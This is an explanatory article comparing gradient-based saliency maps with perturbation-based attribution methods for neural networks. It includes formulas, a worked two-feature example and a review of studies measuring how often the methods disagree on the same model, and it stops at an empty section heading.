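# Combining saliency maps and perturbation tests to explain neural networks

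## What do saliency maps and perturbation tests measure?

Saliency maps and perturbation tests are two families of methods for explaining a single output of a neural network, such as an image classifier's high "dog" score for one photograph. Both give a score to each feature of the input, which may be a pixel, an image region, a word or a column of a table. The list of these scores is called an attribution. A saliency map takes its scores from gradients, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature changes. In a perturbation test, the investigator changes or removes a feature, runs the network again and measures the change in the output.

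For image classifiers, both approaches go back to late 2013. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew saliency maps from the gradient of the class score. Researchers have since developed dozens of variants, and they also apply both approaches to components inside a network, such as attention heads. There, the perturbation test is called activation patching, and a gradient estimate of its effects is called attribution patching.

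### The model, its score and the baseline

For all of these methods, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of $n$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns one number, the score. A network that distinguishes a thousand classes returns a thousand scores, so we first have to pick which class to explain. Most classifiers also end in a softmax, which turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Gradient methods for images usually explain the raw score, while Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability. A class's probability can rise even if its raw score doesn't change, because the scores of other classes can fall. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for that reason when they generated images to represent a class.

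Many of the methods also need a baseline $x'$, a value that represents a feature's absence. An image network with a fixed input size cannot accept an image with missing pixels, so other values must replace them. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zeros, the mean of the data, samples from the training set and blurred copies as common choices. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies the baseline by analogy with how people blame an event on a cause, which involves comparing the event with what would have happened without that cause. It recommends a baseline that carries no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image.

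### Attributions from gradients

**Gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, in which the size of a weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular input, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives:

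$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A saliency map is meant to show which features the score is most sensitive to at a given input. Simonyan and colleagues plotted the absolute value of the gradient and, for colour images, took the largest value across the three channels. Whether to keep the sign depends on the data. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a ball produces negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. In a collection of handwritten digits that are always white, however, a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class.

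The gradient is known to miss an input's effect on the score when the function saturates. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the score is 1 higher than at the baseline $x = 0$.

**Gradient times input.** Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives

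$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input is meant to turn the score's sensitivity to a feature into that feature's contribution to the score. In a linear model, $w_i x_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the score. Smilkov and colleagues note that the multiplication produces sharper pictures, but that some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph rather than the network. Pixels with the value zero also disappear from the map. If black is zero, a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background gets a map without the ball.

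**SmoothGrad.** This method averages the gradients of $m$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to reduce the speckle that makes raw gradient maps hard to read. In 2017 Smilkov and colleagues showed for one image that the partial derivatives at a pixel changed considerably between copies that look identical to a person, and they conjectured that such fluctuations cause the speckle. They recommended noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey later showed that the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of $f$, provided that the gradients keep their signs. This holds for the 2017 formula but not for the survey's own SmoothGrad formula, which takes absolute values before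 averaging. SmoothGrad is not a perturbation test, because it uses only the gradients at the noisy inputs and never compares the scores there.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method divides the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ among the features. The shares add up to exactly that difference, a property called completeness, so the single feature in the saturation example receives 1. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the total against $f(x) - f(x')$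 and add points if the two don't match closely. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a feature equal to its baseline always scores zero. This can mislead in X-rays with a black baseline, because *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) warns that black pixels may mark a fracture.

**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition at the time, computes a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid's $Z$ positions to get a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

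$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The purpose is to locate the regions that raise the score of one class but not of others. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks of 2016), so software stretches it to the size of the image. According to Sarpong and Commey, the averaging can produce maps that misrepresent the prediction. A later variant, HiResCAM, leaves it out.

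### Attributions from perturbation tests

**Occlusion.** The simplest perturbation test replaces one feature or patch $p$ with its baseline value and records the loss:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ set to } x'_p)$$

A perturbation test measures how much the score depends on one part of the input when everything else stays in place. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of photographs with a square to test whether their classifier recognised objects or only their surroundings. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and where it hid the face but left a ball visible, the top class became "tennis ball". In another photograph, the most strongly active feature map responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A component's strong activation is therefore a poor guide to what the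 output depends on.

**LIME.** The remaining tests hide many features at once. A mask $z$ is a list of ones and zeros, and $x_z$ is the input in which features marked 1 keep their values while the others take the baseline. In the account of Sarpong and Commey, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) runs the model on many masked inputs and fits a simple model $g$ to the scores:

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

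LIME aims to approximate the network near one input with a model simple enough to read. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for masks that leave the input close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The simple model's coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attribution.

**Shapley values and KernelSHAP.** Occlusion removes each feature while all the others are present, and that goes wrong when features work only in combination. Take the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Removing either number drops the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion credits each with 1, twice the score there is to share out. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, avoids the double count. Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time in a random order, and note how much the score rises when feature $i$ arrives; the average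 over all orders is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. For the minimum, each number gets 1/2. Integrated gradients gives the whole 1 to $x_1$, the number that limits the result all along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these two answers somewhat subjective.

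An exact Shapley calculation needs the score for every subset of features. KernelSHAP's purpose is to estimate the values from fewer runs. It uses LIME's regression without the penalty and with one specific weight,

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features that the mask keeps. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has weight 0.1 and a mask that keeps five has weight 0.0014, so the fit leans heavily on inputs that are nearly empty or nearly whole. For the empty and the full mask the formula is infinite, and the regression has to match those two scores exactly. Sarpong and Commey report the theorem behind the method: with all masks included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

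**RISE.** Randomised input sampling for explanation skips the regression. It draws $M$ random masks, each keeping a feature with probability $p$, and averages the scores of the masks in which feature $i$ was visible:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{Mp}\sum_{k=1}^{M} f\big(x_{z^{(k)}}\big)\,z_i^{(k)}$$

RISE ranks features by the model's average output when each feature is left unmasked. Because these scores are averages of the output rather than changes in it, a feature with no influence receives the overall mean output, which is rarely zero.

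### Cost and access

Computing the gradient or gradient times input takes one forward pass (a run of the network) and one backward pass, however many features there are. Grad-CAM takes less computation because its backward pass stops early. SmoothGrad repeats both passes for every noisy copy, and integrated gradients repeats them for every point on the line, so these two methods typically need tens or hundreds of pairs of passes.

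Perturbation tests use only forward passes, but usually many of them. Occluding a 224 by 224 image one pixel at a time takes 50,177 runs, one for each pixel and one for the intact image. Larger patches take fewer runs but give less detail. LIME, KernelSHAP with a single baseline, and RISE take one run per mask, and the user chooses the number of masks. Exact Shapley values take $2^n$ runs for $n$ features, which is more than a million for 20 features. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their Grad-CAM maps were very similar to occlusion maps in one example and took orders of magnitude less computation.

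Perturbation tests have the advantage of not needing access to the model's internals. A gradient requires a differentiable model and access to its weights, and Grad-CAM also requires convolutional feature maps. With occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE, a user only has to submit inputs and read scores. Some users can therefore use only perturbation tests. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a computational biologist whose field relies on proprietary models that researchers can only reach through web pages, where they upload data and get predictions back. A drawback of LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE is that their masks are random, so two runs on one image can differ. A radiologist in the same interviews worried that small shifts in the highlighted area could affect a diagnosis.

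### An example by hand

Cost and access would be the only grounds for choosing if the two families measured the same thing. They do not: a gradient describes an infinitesimal change at the input, and a perturbation test describes a finite change to a chosen baseline. Two features are enough to show how far apart the results can be. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\cdot\max(0, x_2 - 1)$$

We can read $f$ as a phone bill that adds a usage fee to a basic charge $x_1$. Usage $x_2$ is free up to an allowance of 1 and costs 10 per unit beyond it. This month the basic charge is 1 and usage is 1.01, so the bill is $1 + 10 \cdot 0.01 = 1.1$. The baseline is zero for both features.

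At this point usage is above the threshold and each extra unit costs 10, so the gradient is (1, 10). Occlusion sets each input to zero in turn. Setting the basic charge to zero lowers the bill from 1.1 to 0.1, a loss of 1, and setting usage to zero lowers it from 1.1 to 1, a loss of 0.1, so occlusion gives (1, 0.1). Both calculations are correct, but usage scores ten times as high as the basic charge under the gradient and a tenth as high under occlusion.

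For integrated gradients, we follow the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1.01). The slope for the basic charge is 1 along the whole line, which gives 1. The slope for usage is 0 until usage reaches 1, then 10 over the last 0.01, which gives $10 \cdot 0.01 = 0.1$. Grad-CAM doesn't apply here because there are no feature maps. The other methods give the following results.

| Method | Basic charge $x_1$ | Usage $x_2$ |
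|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 10.1 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 1 | about 5.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0.1 |
| LIME without penalty | 1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | 1 | 0.1 |
| RISE, each feature kept half the time | 1.05 | 0.6 |

Integrated gradients agrees with the perturbation tests, although it uses only gradients, because it adds them up along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Gradient times input also uses zero as the baseline, but it applies the slope at the input to the whole path. By that calculation, removing the usage would save 10.1 on a bill of 1.1. SmoothGrad reduces the slope but doesn't change the ranking. At any noise level, more than half of the noisy copies lie above the threshold, so its expected score for usage stays above 5.

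The reversal is due entirely to the size of the change. Lowering usage by 0.005 reduces the bill by 0.05, or 10 per unit, as the gradient indicates. Lowering it by 0.1 reduces the bill by 0.1, or 1 per unit. Lowering it by the full 1.01 also reduces the bill by 0.1, which is roughly 0.1 per unit. A customer about to make another call needs the first rate, while one who wants to know what this month's usage cost needs the total reduction in the last case.

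The threshold can also make coarse numerical approximations of integrated gradients inaccurate. With 20 evenly spaced points, only the last is above the allowance, and the attribution to usage is 0.505 instead of 0.1. The attributions then total 1.505 on a bill of 1.1, a discrepancy that the check recommended by Sundararajan and colleagues would reveal. With 100 points, the attribution to usage is 0.101.

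The function is built to produce this result. It proves that two correct methods can rank features in opposite orders, but it does not show how often that happens in trained networks.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. Sarpong and Commey credit this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that research on language models often confuses the two. In the phone bill example, the gradient and the occlusion scores are both faithful, but to different properties of the function. A claim of faithfulness therefore means little unless we specify the score, the size of the change and any baseline used.

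In a real network, we can't tell from a formula which inputs matter, so it is easy to judge a saliency map by how plausible it looks. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a network labels "greyhound". The gradient and SmoothGrad maps highlight the dog and some patches around the book, while the Grad-CAM map highlights only the book. We can't tell from the picture alone whether the network relied on the book. It may have, even though most people would reject the Grad-CAM map.

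An attribution that looks implausible can be useful because it may reveal a fault in the network. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they require, and the method identified the name "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question. The name doesn't indicate a yes/no question in English, but the network may well have relied on it, and the paper treats this as a fault.

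The same confusion affects how researchers have judged the methods. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and preferred SmoothGrad to the plain gradient and integrated gradients because its highlights kept more closely to the object. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth and that the scattered pixels in raw gradient maps might accurately show how the network decides, in which case a tidier map would be less faithful. Sarpong and Commey note that scoring maps against boxes people have drawn around objects has the same weakness, since a map can fill the box perfectly while the network relies on the background. The mismatch also occurs in text. On ERASER, a 2020 benchmark in which people marked the words that justify each answer, attributions that do well when tested against the model often fail to pick out the marked words.

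## How often do the methods disagree about the same model?

Different methods often give conflicting attributions for the same output of the same trained model. How often they conflict depends on which methods we compare, what counts as a feature and how we measure agreement. In a 2022 study of image classification, the rank correlation was 0.90 for one pair of methods and 0.001 for another. Most of the detailed measurements date from 2021 and 2022 and concern networks that are small by current standards. Agreement was also weak in a 2026 measurement on models that process DNA sequences.

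### Six measures of agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies about what they meant by disagreement. All 25 regularly used LIME, gradient methods or SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

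The data scientists cared mainly about the top five to ten features, their order and signs. One recalled a loan denial for which bankruptcy counted toward refusal in one explanation and toward approval in another. 24 of the 25 did not think raw scores from different methods were comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted line while SHAP returns shares of a probability. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined six measures that use only the order and signs of the scores.

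Four of the measures look at the top $k$ features. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in explanations $a$ and $b$, and let $r_a(i)$ and $s_a(i)$ be the position and the sign of feature $i$ in explanation $a$. Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

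Rank agreement counts a common feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign:

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(i) = r_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : s_a(i) = s_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign, so it can never exceed the other three.

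The remaining two measures compare the order of all $n$ features, or of a selection that interests the user. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which without ties is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i \big(r_a(i) - r_b(i)\big)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Suppose two methods explain a model's decision on a loan application with five features:

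| Feature | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | +0.15 |
| Debt | −0.30 | +0.25 |
| Savings | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Years in job | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Age | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With $k = 3$, the top features are income, debt and savings in A, and savings, debt and income in B. Both lists contain the same three features, so feature agreement is 3/3 = 1. Only debt has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Income and savings have the same sign in both, but debt does not, so sign agreement is 2/3. No feature matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.

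If we rank all five features by absolute score, income and savings each move two places and the others keep their ranks. The rank correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 8/120 = 0.6$. Three of the ten pairs change order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.7. The same two explanations therefore agree perfectly, partly or not at all, depending on the measure.

The measures also have different expected values for unrelated rankings. For two random rankings, the expected rank correlation is 0, the expected pairwise rank agreement is 0.5, and the expected feature agreement for the top $k$ of $n$ features is $k/n$. A feature agreement of 0.7 would be impressive for the top 5 of 100 features. For the top 5 of 7, random rankings average 0.71 and cannot fall below 0.6, because two sets of five must share at least three features.

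### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues applied two perturbation tests, LIME and KernelSHAP, and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, records of 4,937 criminal defendants | 7 columns | logistic regression, neural network, two tree-based models |
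| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants | 20 columns | the same four types |
| AG News, 127,600 sentences from news articles | words | a recurrent network |
| ImageNet classes, with photographs from PASCAL VOC | pixels or image regions | ResNet-18, a convolutional network |

The gradient methods could not be used on the tree-based models, which have no gradients. The sampling methods were run enough times for their attributions to settle, to keep random variation out of the comparison.

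For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients. The latter two methods ranked the two inputs in the phone bill example in opposite orders because of a threshold just below the input, so their agreement on COMPAS suggests that such thresholds mattered little for this network. Krishna and colleagues observed slightly higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures, but they used the top 5 of 7 features, for which even unrelated rankings score highly by chance.

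Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which the researchers thought might reflect its larger number of features, and stronger still on text. For the news sentences, they compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but this can overstate the disagreement because rank agreement counts only words in identical positions. If two methods pick the same 11 words in the same order, except that one moves the eleventh word to first place, the other ten shift by one and rank agreement is zero. The rank correlations on text were higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others. The gradient methods agreed more with each other than with either of the perturbation tests, LIME and KernelSHAP.

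The results vary most on images. Krishna and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP on image regions that people had outlined, and the two agreed closely on all six measures, with a rank correlation of 0.8977 and a feature agreement of 0.9535. They ran the gradient methods on individual pixels, where the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

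They suggested that disagreement may depend on how finely we divide the image. Their experiment cannot establish this because the methods changed along with the features. LIME and KernelSHAP use the same kind of regression, whereas SmoothGrad and integrated gradients measure different properties of the model. To isolate the effect of the features, we would have to add up each gradient method's pixel scores within each region and compare the totals. They also never compared a gradient method with a perturbation test on images, so we cannot use 0.90 or 0.001 to judge how well a saliency map matches a perturbation test of the same photograph.

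Later summaries have left out this variation. Sarpong and Commey describe Krishna and colleagues' result as median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. Krishna and colleagues report no such overall median, and they found a correlation of 0.90 on images between LIME and KernelSHAP, which many people treat as interchangeable.

### How people chose between conflicting explanations

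In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people (24 according to the paper's introduction), 13 from academia and 12 from industry, to compare explanations of the COMPAS network. Each person saw five pairs of explanations, with feature scores shown as bars, and rated how far each pair agreed. In 68 percent of the answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most strongly, which favoured agreement. However, participants could also see the signs and sizes of the scores, which a rank correlation may not reflect.

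Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient times input in 7.0 percent. In 38 percent of cases they answered "it depends". The most common reasons for a choice were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33 percent), that its explanation matched the participant's intuition (32 percent), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 percent), and none of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model.

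The study's best-known figure is that 86 percent of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way to decide. This represents 12 of the 14 people who reported disagreements in a final questionnaire about everyday work. Of the study's 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods in their work, and 19 answered the relevant questions, including those 14. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite or the best-documented software package, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The result is a useful record of how some practitioners worked in 2022, but the sample is too small to estimate how common these habits were then or are now.

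### Recurrent networks and transformers

A year earlier, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) had found in *Order in the Court* that agreement depends heavily on the model. They compared a recurrent network with DistilBERT, a compact transformer, on five text datasets. In SST-2 and IMDb, the task is to judge whether a movie review is positive. In SNLI and MultiNLI, it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora, whether two questions are duplicates. For 500 test examples from each dataset, they ranked the words by importance using LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes the difference from a baseline score backwards through the network, layer by layer. They also used Grad-SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, Deep-SHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, and the networks' attention weights.

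The measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Excluding attention and comparisons between a method and its SHAP counterpart, the mean correlation was 0.43 for the recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT. On average, two methods therefore ordered about 71 percent of word pairs the same way for the recurrent network and 55 percent for DistilBERT, compared with 50 percent for random rankings.

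Two pairs of methods show how much these averages conceal. LIME and integrated gradients compare a perturbation test with a gradient method, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both work backwards through the network:

| Dataset | LIME and integrated gradients: recurrent | LIME and integrated gradients: DistilBERT | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT: recurrent | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT: DistilBERT |
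|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| IMDb | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| MultiNLI | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Quora | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

On SST-2, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produced almost the same ranking for the recurrent network but almost unrelated rankings for DistilBERT. Across the five datasets, integrated gradients agreed more with LIME (0.17 on average) than with DeepLIFT (0.11) on DistilBERT. So DistilBERT did not show the main divide between gradient methods and perturbation tests that Krishna and colleagues found for their recurrent network. We cannot tell from one small transformer whether this holds for today's much larger language models. Neely and colleagues doubt that agreement is a valid test of an explanation's quality, so they did not take the low figures as proof that the methods are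 bad.

### Does rank correlation exaggerate disagreement?

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that rank correlation makes disagreement look worse than it is. A typical sentence has a few important words and many that score near zero, and tiny differences in score can reverse the order of the unimportant ones. In their example, two methods explain why a classifier labels a seven-word sentence about the film *Rashomon* positive. One scores "great" at 1.00 and the other at 0.80. The remaining six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. Six word pairs are in the same order and 15 are reversed, so Kendall's correlation is $(6 - 15)/21 = -0.43$, although both methods score "great" far above the other words.

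Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves. For attributions $a$ and $b$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

and comes to 0.99 in the example. Pearson's correlation stays the same if we multiply all of one method's scores by a positive number or add a constant to them. This partly answers the data scientists who told Krishna and colleagues that raw scores are not comparable, since a mere difference in units has no effect.

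To test the idea, Jukić and colleagues trained a recurrent network and DistilBERT on four text datasets and compared four methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and their SHAP variants. Pearson's correlation between methods was higher than Kendall's throughout. On the recurrent network, Pearson's averaged 0.64 across the datasets and Kendall's 0.47. On DistilBERT, the averages were 0.33 and 0.17. These averages include the pairs of closely related methods that Neely and colleagues left out. One such pair, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, correlated perfectly on the recurrent network, which raises the average for that model.

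The higher numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Pearson and Kendall correlations use different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of $r$ corresponds to a Kendall correlation of $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, so 0.64 becomes about 0.44 and 0.33 becomes about 0.21, close to the Kendall values that Jukić and colleagues measured. The conversion is rough, because word scores are usually more lopsided than a normal distribution. Rank correlation can mislead, as the *Rashomon* example proves, but the averages do not show that it misled much in practice. Agreement on DistilBERT was low by either measure.

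Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness. A single word with a very large score can push it close to 1 regardless of the other scores, so it is a poor choice for finding the second and third most important words. Similarly, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a 2026 paper on repeated SHAP runs for the same prediction, notes that two attributions can have close values but different top features. The choice of measure should therefore depend on how the explanation will be used. If a loan officer will read only the top three reasons, we need to know whether those three change.

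Jukić and colleagues also found that the methods agreed less on easy examples than on some harder ones. They grouped examples by how often a network classified them correctly over five rounds of training. Pearson's correlation averaged about 0.30 for examples the network always got right and 0.44 for those it got right two or three times. They suspect that the easy examples contain so much evidence for the correct class that small changes barely affect the output, which leaves gradient methods with little information.

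Training also affects how much the methods agree. Adding a penalty that keeps the network's internal representation of each word close to its original representation raised the average Pearson correlation between methods on DistilBERT from 0.33 to 0.55, with almost no change in classification performance. Two networks can therefore do a task about equally well even though the methods agree considerably more about one than the other.

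All of these measures compare features within a single prediction. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) repeated the COMPAS comparison and also compared each feature's scores across many defendants. Within a prediction, the methods again disagreed considerably about the order of the features. Across predictions, the scores correlated strongly for all methods except those that use plain gradients. For example, suppose one method gives age a score of 3, 2 and 1 for three defendants and another gives 1, 0 and −1. By both methods, age counted most for the first defendant and least for the third, but the methods may rank age very differently among each defendant's features. Koenen and Wright attribute much of the disagreement to such differences in how methods measure an effect.

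### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) also found that different methods gave inconsistent rankings on the same data, but they did not hold the model fixed. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, they compared 14 ways of ranking the columns of a table by importance. They drew up to 100 new training sets from each dataset and measured how similar the top-ranked columns were.

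Six of the 14 methods fit their own models: LASSO and ridge regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, another tree-based model. In a comparison between LASSO's coefficients and integrated gradients on a neural network, both the model and the method differ. If a table lists each person's height in both centimetres and inches, LASSO may use one column and the network the other, and two completely accurate attributions would then have different top features. Gan and colleagues found the best agreement among tree-based methods and among linear ones, as we would expect if the models caused much of the difference. The other eight methods, including saliency maps, occlusion and Shapley values, explain an already trained model. Only comparisons among methods applied to the same trained model can measure how often they disagree about it, and the overall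 finding mixes these with other comparisons.

The study is also limited for our purposes because Gan and colleagues added up the scores from single predictions over the whole training set to get one ranking per method, and differences between individual predictions can cancel out in these totals. The results are still useful in practice because they show that two analysts who study the same data with different tools will often disagree about which features are important.

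Changing the model alone can produce strong disagreement. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) applies one explanation approach to each set of similarly accurate models for understanding street scenes. It measures agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no consensus among several rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The average was 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also changes the model while using only SHAP, and contrasts this design with that of Krishna and colleagues, who compared different methods on the same model.

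Two other papers report good agreement under particular conditions. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP and a second importance score ranked features consistently for elite leagues but less so for university football. In *CALM* (2026), SHAP and LIME largely agreed on the words that most influenced a language model's detection of stereotypes. But the comparison covers the 50 words with the highest average scores across the two methods, which favours words that score highly on both. It also averages over a whole test set, so it doesn't show whether the methods agree about any particular sentence.

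Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, trained three genomic foundation models (large networks pretrained on DNA) to predict where five proteins bind, then used five methods to explain each trained model's individual predictions for the test sequences. The highest average Spearman rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for LIME and in silico mutagenesis, a perturbation test that changes the letters of a DNA sequence. This corresponds to roughly 0.25 on Kendall's scale, again assuming normally distributed scores, which is in the same range as many of the 2021 results for DistilBERT.

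The top features matched better than the full rankings. Zhou and colleagues compared the 20 highest-scoring positions using the Jaccard index, the number of positions in both lists divided by the number in either. The highest average was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which corresponds to a feature agreement of about 0.66. For example, two lists of 20 that share 13 positions contain 27 different positions, which gives an index of 13/27, or 0.48. Zhou and colleagues therefore understate the overlap when they conclude that the methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions.

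The lowest rank correlation, −0.021, was between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one position in the sequence affects the model's predictions at the other positions. The Jacobian doesn't explain the binding prediction, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that the two methods contradict each other. Agreement was also weak among the four methods other than the Jacobian, with no pair correlating above 0.373.

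Readers of genomics papers would rarely notice such disagreements. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract the methods from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025 and found that 86 percent relied on a single explanation method. By contrast, the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed almost always compared several methods.

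## Why do the methods disagree?

Two explanations of the same output can differ for three reasons. The methods may measure different quantities, as the gradient and occlusion do in the phone bill example. An analyst may have run one method twice with different settings, such as a different baseline. Or one of the explanations may be a noisy estimate from too few random samples. Only the noise goes away with more computation. The first two causes overlap, because changing a setting such as the baseline can also change what the scores mean.

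Explanations can also conflict because the models differ, which is a separate problem from disagreement between methods but can be just as large. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared the SHAP rankings of pairs of models that made the same prediction, and found a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons. Agreement averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one.

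### Five choices behind the scores

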